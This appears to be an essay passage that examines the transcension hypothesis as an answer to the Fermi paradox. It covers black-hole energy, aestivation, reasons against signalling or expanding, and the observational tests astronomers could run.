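A civilization could get far more energy from matter by dropping it toward a black hole than by fusing it. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.7% of the fuel's mass as energy, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star radiates only about 0.07% of its total mass over its lifetime. Matter that spirals down to the closest stable orbit around a non-spinning black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as energy, eight times the yield of fusion. Around a black hole with the maximum spin, it releases 42%.

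A black hole's spin also stores energy. Vidal describes a method that Roger Penrose proposed in 1969, in which an operator drops matter near a spinning hole so that part of it falls in and the rest flies out with more energy than all of it had at first. The extra energy comes from the hole's spin, which slows. In principle, an operator could extract up to 29% of the mass of a hole with maximum spin as energy.

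This energy is available only outside the horizon, so it gives a civilization a reason to settle near a large black hole but not to enter it. That reason is also hard to reconcile with STEM compression, because minds that need less and less energy have little use for the most powerful source in the galaxy.

### Cold instead of density

Heat is central to a rival view of what an advanced civilization would want. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must give off a minimum amount of heat:

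E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. At room temperature, this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. Even a computer that otherwise never erases anything will make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits.

This is a serious problem for very dense machines, because they have little surface to lose heat through. Lloyd calculates that his one-litre computer would overheat if it made more than about one error in every ten billion operations. Even at that rate, it would have to take in and give off about 4×10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. He concludes that it would have to run well below its maximum speed.

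If computing takes less energy in the cold, a civilization might do best to wait for the universe to cool. Sandberg and colleagues call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer sleep of some animals. In about 1.4 trillion years, the universe's expansion will have cooled the background to its final temperature, about 3×10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. A joule would then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The energy in the Earth's mass could then power more computing than the energy in the whole observable universe could now.

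The practical gain would be smaller. The universe will cool to about 10⁻⁸ kelvin in some 270 billion years. Below that temperature, errors come mainly from quantum effects that further cooling does not remove. A civilization that waited only until then could still do a few hundred million times as much computing as it could today. At the final temperature, a civilization the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit.

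The aestivation hypothesis, like Smart's, gives civilizations a reason to live near black holes, since giant ones may be the coldest heat sinks available today. Sandberg and colleagues note that a black hole of a billion solar masses will stay colder than the background radiation for another 520 billion years. A civilization could live at a comfortable distance and dump its heat into the hole. The two hypotheses otherwise conflict, because Sandberg and colleagues assume that civilizations expand over large volumes to secure resources before going to sleep, whereas Smart's civilizations never expand.

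Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the case for waiting. They argue that it assumes a computer can get rid of its disorder only by releasing it into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of other things that can absorb disorder because they are out of balance with each other. For example, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasing of bits and push the disorder into the colder body until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far out of balance the bodies were at the start, not on the temperature of the sky. A civilization that does this now loses nothing it could have gained by waiting.

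Waiting helps only once a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such imbalance. Bennett and colleagues do find that the number of erasures grows from then on as the background gets colder. They caution that their model leaves out some features of a real expanding universe, such as the thinning of the radiation, and that these could undermine both sides' conclusions.

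Their reply also weakens the case for density. They point out that a computer wastes less energy on friction when it performs each step more slowly, so a civilization that is short of order rather than hardware should not run its machines at full speed. But more matter always helps. A civilization can use even inert matter to build insulated containers, trap some of today's background radiation inside and exploit the temperature difference later, when the sky is colder. On this account, a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible has a reason to take over as much of the universe as it can.

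## Why no one would signal or expand, and what telescopes could show

A densely packed civilization could still send out messages or probes, so Smart gives two separate reasons why it would not, one practical and one moral.

The practical reason not to signal is that light takes so long to travel between civilizations. If the nearest civilization is 100 light years away, a message and its answer take 200 years. A civilization with 600 years left before transcension has time for three exchanges, and both sides will have changed enormously between exchanges.

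The distance of 100 light years is optimistic. Neighbours would be that close throughout the Milky Way's disc only if roughly eight million civilizations existed at once. *Humanity will need to survive about 400,000 years* (2022) reports a pessimistic estimate of about 111, in which case humans would have to last another 400,000 years to hold a two-way conversation. Longer distances strengthen Smart's point, but his 600 years is only an extrapolation of Moore's law, and the point weakens if civilizations last longer. Those that lasted a million years could complete 5,000 exchanges over 100 light years.

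A civilization can also broadcast without waiting for a reply. Smart argues that a one-way message from an advanced civilization would make its receivers into copies of the sender, because they would adopt its answers instead of finding their own. The two civilizations would then have less to teach each other when they eventually met. He therefore expects advanced civilizations to follow a moral rule against sending messages or probes to younger ones. This is a form of the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973 and which holds that advanced civilizations leave younger ones alone, much as wardens leave the animals in a nature reserve.

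Statistics supports the idea that copies are worth less. Suppose n civilizations each estimate the same unknown quantity, and any two of their errors have correlation ρ. Their average is then as accurate as that of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The findings of a thousand civilizations working independently (ρ = 0) are equivalent to a thousand independent estimates, but if the civilizations have all learned from the same broadcast and ρ is 0.5, their findings are equivalent to only about two.

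But a simple beacon would reveal that the sender exists and give the receivers almost nothing to copy. Even detailed one-way messages might not turn the receivers into copies of the sender. Medieval scholars in Europe received the works of long-dead Greek authors, and their successors developed a very different science. A warning could also save a young civilization from destroying itself, and a dead civilization contributes less diversity than a partial copy. Smart can discount this benefit only because he thinks civilizations rarely fail as they mature. The rule also assumes that civilizations will one day meet, which the physics of black holes makes doubtful.

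Humans, the only civilization we know of, have already broken the rule against signaling. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. This does not refute Smart's hypothesis, which allows for brief broadcasts by young civilizations.

### The need for almost no exceptions

The physicist and novelist David Brin objected that some groups, which he called "biker gangs", would ignore the rule and go out into space anyway. Smart replied that such rule-breakers are rare developmental failures.

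Civilizations that expand would have to be extremely rare. Smart uses a range of 2 million to 2 billion civilizations. For an even chance that none of them expands, the failure rate must be below about one in three million at the lower figure and one in three billion at the higher. Biological development is much less reliable than that. In the United States, about one baby in 33 has a birth defect. The comparison with embryos is also flawed because an embryo that fails badly usually dies, while a civilization that "fails" by expanding multiplies, as Leitl pointed out.

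The rule-breakers would not need fast ships either. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), the astronomer Jason Wright calculates that probes traveling from star to star at about Voyager's speed could reach every star in the galaxy within 2 billion years.

The problem gets worse if civilizations can cross between galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) imagine a 30-gram self-copying machine, launched in huge numbers from fixed launchers and carrying rockets only to slow down. A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would power the launches. Sending probes to every galaxy within reach would take at most about six hours of the swarm's output. With a 500-tonne machine, based on a cautious design from 1980, it would take up to 11,400 years, still very short by cosmic standards.

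They then calculate how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached us by now. At half the speed of light, probes that left two billion years ago could have come from 2.57 million galaxies. At 99% of light speed, probes that left five billion years ago could have come from 388 million. If each of the 2.57 million galaxies had produced two million civilizations in time, Smart's hypothesis would need a failure rate below about one in seven trillion.

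Armstrong and Sandberg admit that their design is sensitive to rocket efficiency and to dust between galaxies. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, probes would have difficulty getting beyond our local group of galaxies. That would rule out most of the extra galaxies as sources of probes, but the problem would remain within the Milky Way.

Armstrong and Sandberg's argument about motives is harder for Smart to answer, because it applies to groups within a civilization. Some people would want to fill the universe with good lives, others would leave because of religious conviction or a love of exploration, and criminals or persecuted minorities might want to get away. Even a government with no interest in space might send "police probes" everywhere to stop such groups from escaping, or to stop another civilization from taking the resources first. Every member of every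 civilization would have to converge on restraint, whatever their values, and Armstrong and Sandberg think this may be hard to believe.

They describe one way the universe could be quiet without so much agreement among civilizations. A single early civilization could place probes everywhere and program them to prevent anyone else from expanding. This would pass Ćirković's test for a good explanation, since one decision would account for the silence of a whole region. It would also provide an enforcer, which Smart's version of the zoo hypothesis lacks. But it requires at least one civilization to expand on the largest possible scale, and Smart says advanced civilizations never expand.

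### Doing both

Smart's argument mostly shows why a civilization would keep its main activities in inner space, but not why it would keep everything there. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that a civilization could do nearly all its computing at home and still send backups to other stars using little energy. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5×10¹³ joules, about as much as the sunlight that falls on one square kilometre in space near Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years.

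Ivliev puts the choice as an inequality:

pV > c

Here p is the chance per billion years that a local catastrophe destroys a civilization with no backup, V is the value the civilization places on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the backups. He argues that since c is tiny, a civilization would refuse backups only if it faced no risk at all or did not care about its long-term future.

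The inequality is too simple. Its left side should include the chance that a backup works, because a small archive that nobody revives saves nothing. Smart would also add the harm that a probe might do to a younger civilization. But a probe could sit silently on a lifeless asteroid, where it would be unlikely to influence anyone, and even a modest chance of success might outweigh so small a downside.

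If the exceptions to Smart's rule send only small, slow, silent probes, the sky could look empty even though some civilizations expand. Smart would still have to give up "invariably" and explain why none of the exceptions became conspicuous. Ivliev instead thinks that old civilizations capable of sending such probes probably never arose close enough to reach us, since that explanation does not require all of them to show the same restraint.

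Costa-Leite's preprint *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026) proposes a variant in which advanced intelligences escape detection through "unconstrained transcension". In his abstract, Smart writes of "constrained transcension". He uses constraints to explain why every civilization takes the same path, so a version without them would have to explain the lack of exceptions some other way.

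The silence may not need any of these explanations. As Ivliev summarizes their 2019 paper, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that biology is so uncertain that we could easily be alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe. As a simplified example, suppose someone thinks the Milky Way is equally likely to have produced two million other civilizations or none. The expected number is a million, which makes the silence look very strange, yet there is an even chance that nobody is there. This removes much of the need for Smart's hypothesis, though it doesn't refute it.

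### How many signals should there be?

Even if every civilization eventually goes quiet, young ones would leak radio signals, as humans do. Smart estimates that 2 million to 2 billion civilizations, each audible for 200 years, would leave 20 to 20,000 signals for us to detect.

The estimate depends on how far apart in time these civilizations arose. Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part VII* describes a model in which civilizations appear at a constant rate and each sends out an expanding shell of radio waves. A civilization that broadcasts for 200 years produces a shell 200 light years thick, which takes 200 years to pass Earth, however long ago the civilization died. *Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy* shows that the average number of transmissions arriving at Earth therefore equals the number of civilizations now transmitting. For N civilizations that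 arise evenly over T years, this number is:

200 × N / T

Smart's range of 20 to 20,000 requires T to be 20 million years. That is a very short time for every civilization in the galaxy to arise, given that the median Earth-like planet is about 1.9 billion years older than ours. If the civilizations arose over 2 billion years, the range falls to 0.2 to 200. At the lower end, the chance of no signal would be about 82%.

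Telescopes would also have to be sensitive enough to detect these signals. Suppose they could detect leakage from 1,000 light years away, much farther than today's telescopes could pick up ordinary broadcasts like ours. That range would cover about 0.04% of a galactic disc 100,000 light years across, so even if there were 200 signals in the disc, only 0.08 would be within range on average. The lack of detections so far is therefore weak evidence about how many young civilizations there are.

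### Signs with ordinary explanations

Around 2012 Smart hoped that astronomers could test his hypothesis within about a decade. He predicted several signs, but each has an ordinary explanation, and as of late 2026 none has given a clear result.

One sign of transcension would be a signal that stops when its senders move into inner space. But a signal could also stop because its senders died or changed their equipment. In *Don't Blink*, Koberlein recalls Carl Sagan's idea of a "communication horizon", beyond which a civilization's technology is too advanced for us to detect. A civilization that switched from radio to neutrino beams would seem to vanish even if it stayed where it was.

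A recent search shows how hard such a sign would be to recognize. SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' computers to analyse radio data, has reduced twelve billion detections to about 100 that deserve a second look. Behind the Black's *No alien civilizations?* reports that the team has been pointing China's FAST radio telescope at these candidates, although the project's co-founder David Anderson doesn't expect to find an alien signal. If a source has gone quiet, its senders might have transcended, but the original detection is much more likely to have been interference from Earth. Even if real signals lasted 200 years, only about one in ten would end within any 20-year gap between observations.

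The Square Kilometre Array, a pair of very large radio telescopes under construction in Australia and South Africa, should eventually be able to detect fainter signals. The Australian telescope produced its first image in March 2025 with less than 1% of its planned antennas.

Smart also predicts a "galactic transcension zone", an inner region of the galaxy with few or no living planets, because civilizations there would have had a head start and already left. However, many astronomers expect the inner galaxy to be a bad place for life anyway, because stars are crowded together there and nearby supernovae are more common. Exoplanet surveys can't yet test either idea, because astronomers would need a map of living planets to look for such a region. By late 2025 they had confirmed about 6,000 planets around other stars, mostly in our part of the galaxy, but they have not confirmed life on any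 of them.

A third sign would be a planet that tugs on its star but never visibly dims it. If a civilization turned its planet into a black hole, the black hole's gravity would still make the star wobble, but an Earth-mass black hole is less than two centimetres across and would block no noticeable light. But most ordinary planets don't dim their stars as seen from Earth either, because their orbits never take them across our line of sight. A planet in an orbit like ours around a star like the Sun has only about a 0.5% chance of being aligned so that we could see it cross.

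Astronomers could instead check whether fewer planets than expected cross in front of their stars. If a tenth of the planets in Earth-like orbits were black holes, detecting the shortage with even modest confidence would require a sample with about 400 expected crossings, or roughly 86,000 planets found solely by their gravitational tug on their stars.

Gaia, a European space telescope that mapped nearly two billion stars before it stopped observing in 2025, can find planets by the wobble they cause in their stars. The European Space Agency scheduled the next large release of Gaia data for December 2026. But a planet and a black hole of the same mass produce the same wobble, so Gaia can only supply candidates. An image could settle some cases. Astronomers had inferred a giant planet around the nearby star Epsilon Indi A from the star's motion, and in 2024 the James Webb Space Telescope photographed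 the planet's glow, which a black hole of that mass would not have had.

### X-ray binaries

The most distinctive sign Smart proposes is an X-ray binary in which a Sun-like star is about 1,000 times heavier than its companion, which would have about the mass of Jupiter. In an ordinary X-ray binary, a neutron star or black hole pulls gas off a star, and the gas heats up and emits X-rays as it spirals in. Dying stars leave black holes at least a few times heavier than the Sun, so a confirmed black hole as light as Jupiter would be remarkable. It still might not be artificial, because some physicists think small black holes could have formed just after the Big Bang.

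A false alarm is much more likely. Many young Sun-like stars emit X-rays themselves, and one with an ordinary giant planet in a close orbit could look like Smart's system. Some neutron stars also have companions about as light as Jupiter, which gives the right mass ratio, but in those systems the neutron star is the heavier object.

Gaia has found black holes with ordinary stars orbiting them, but the black holes are heavier than the stars, the reverse of what the transcension hypothesis predicts. The first, Gaia BH1, consists of a Sun-like star and a black hole nearly ten times as heavy as the Sun. The system emits no detectable X-rays.

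Vidal goes further than Smart and suggests that astronomers may have already found advanced civilizations. He points to 18 known X-ray binaries in which a black hole draws gas from a star, and proposes that some of them could be civilizations that feed on a star to power black-hole technology. The black hole in these systems is typically heavier than the star. In GRO J1655-40, one of his examples, it is about three times as heavy.

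Smart expects advanced civilizations to fade from view, while Vidal's would be among the brightest X-ray sources in the galaxy. The history of human energy use favours Vidal. But X-ray binaries form naturally, and Vidal grants that they may all be natural. He replies that a civilization could take over a natural system, as humans put dams on waterfalls.

Smart suggests looking for signs of control in the flow of gas, but astronomers would first have to know how steady or irregular a natural flow can be. He also notes that X-ray binaries are unusually common within about three light years of the galactic centre and wonders whether civilizations are migrating there. Crowding alone may explain this, since black holes and stars pair up more often where they are packed together. His suggestion that a black hole lighter than three Suns might be artificial has also weakened, because two neutron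 stars can form such a black hole when they merge, and astronomers think a merger they observed in 2017 probably did.

### Waste heat

A civilization that captured most of a star's light would have to release the energy as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. Ivliev cites a survey that used data from NASA's WISE telescope to look for whole galaxies altered in this way and found no obvious case. Smart would expect that result, but so would someone who thinks civilizations are rare or expand quietly.

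Searches of individual stars have produced candidates. In 2024, Project Hephaistos examined about five million stars and found seven with more infrared light than it could easily explain. Other astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of them in the sky, which suggests that dusty galaxies behind the stars are producing the extra infrared light. A confirmed case would be a problem for Smart's hypothesis, although the civilization might not have transcended yet. Many cases, or a single star that had clearly been in use for millions of years, would be strong evidence against it.
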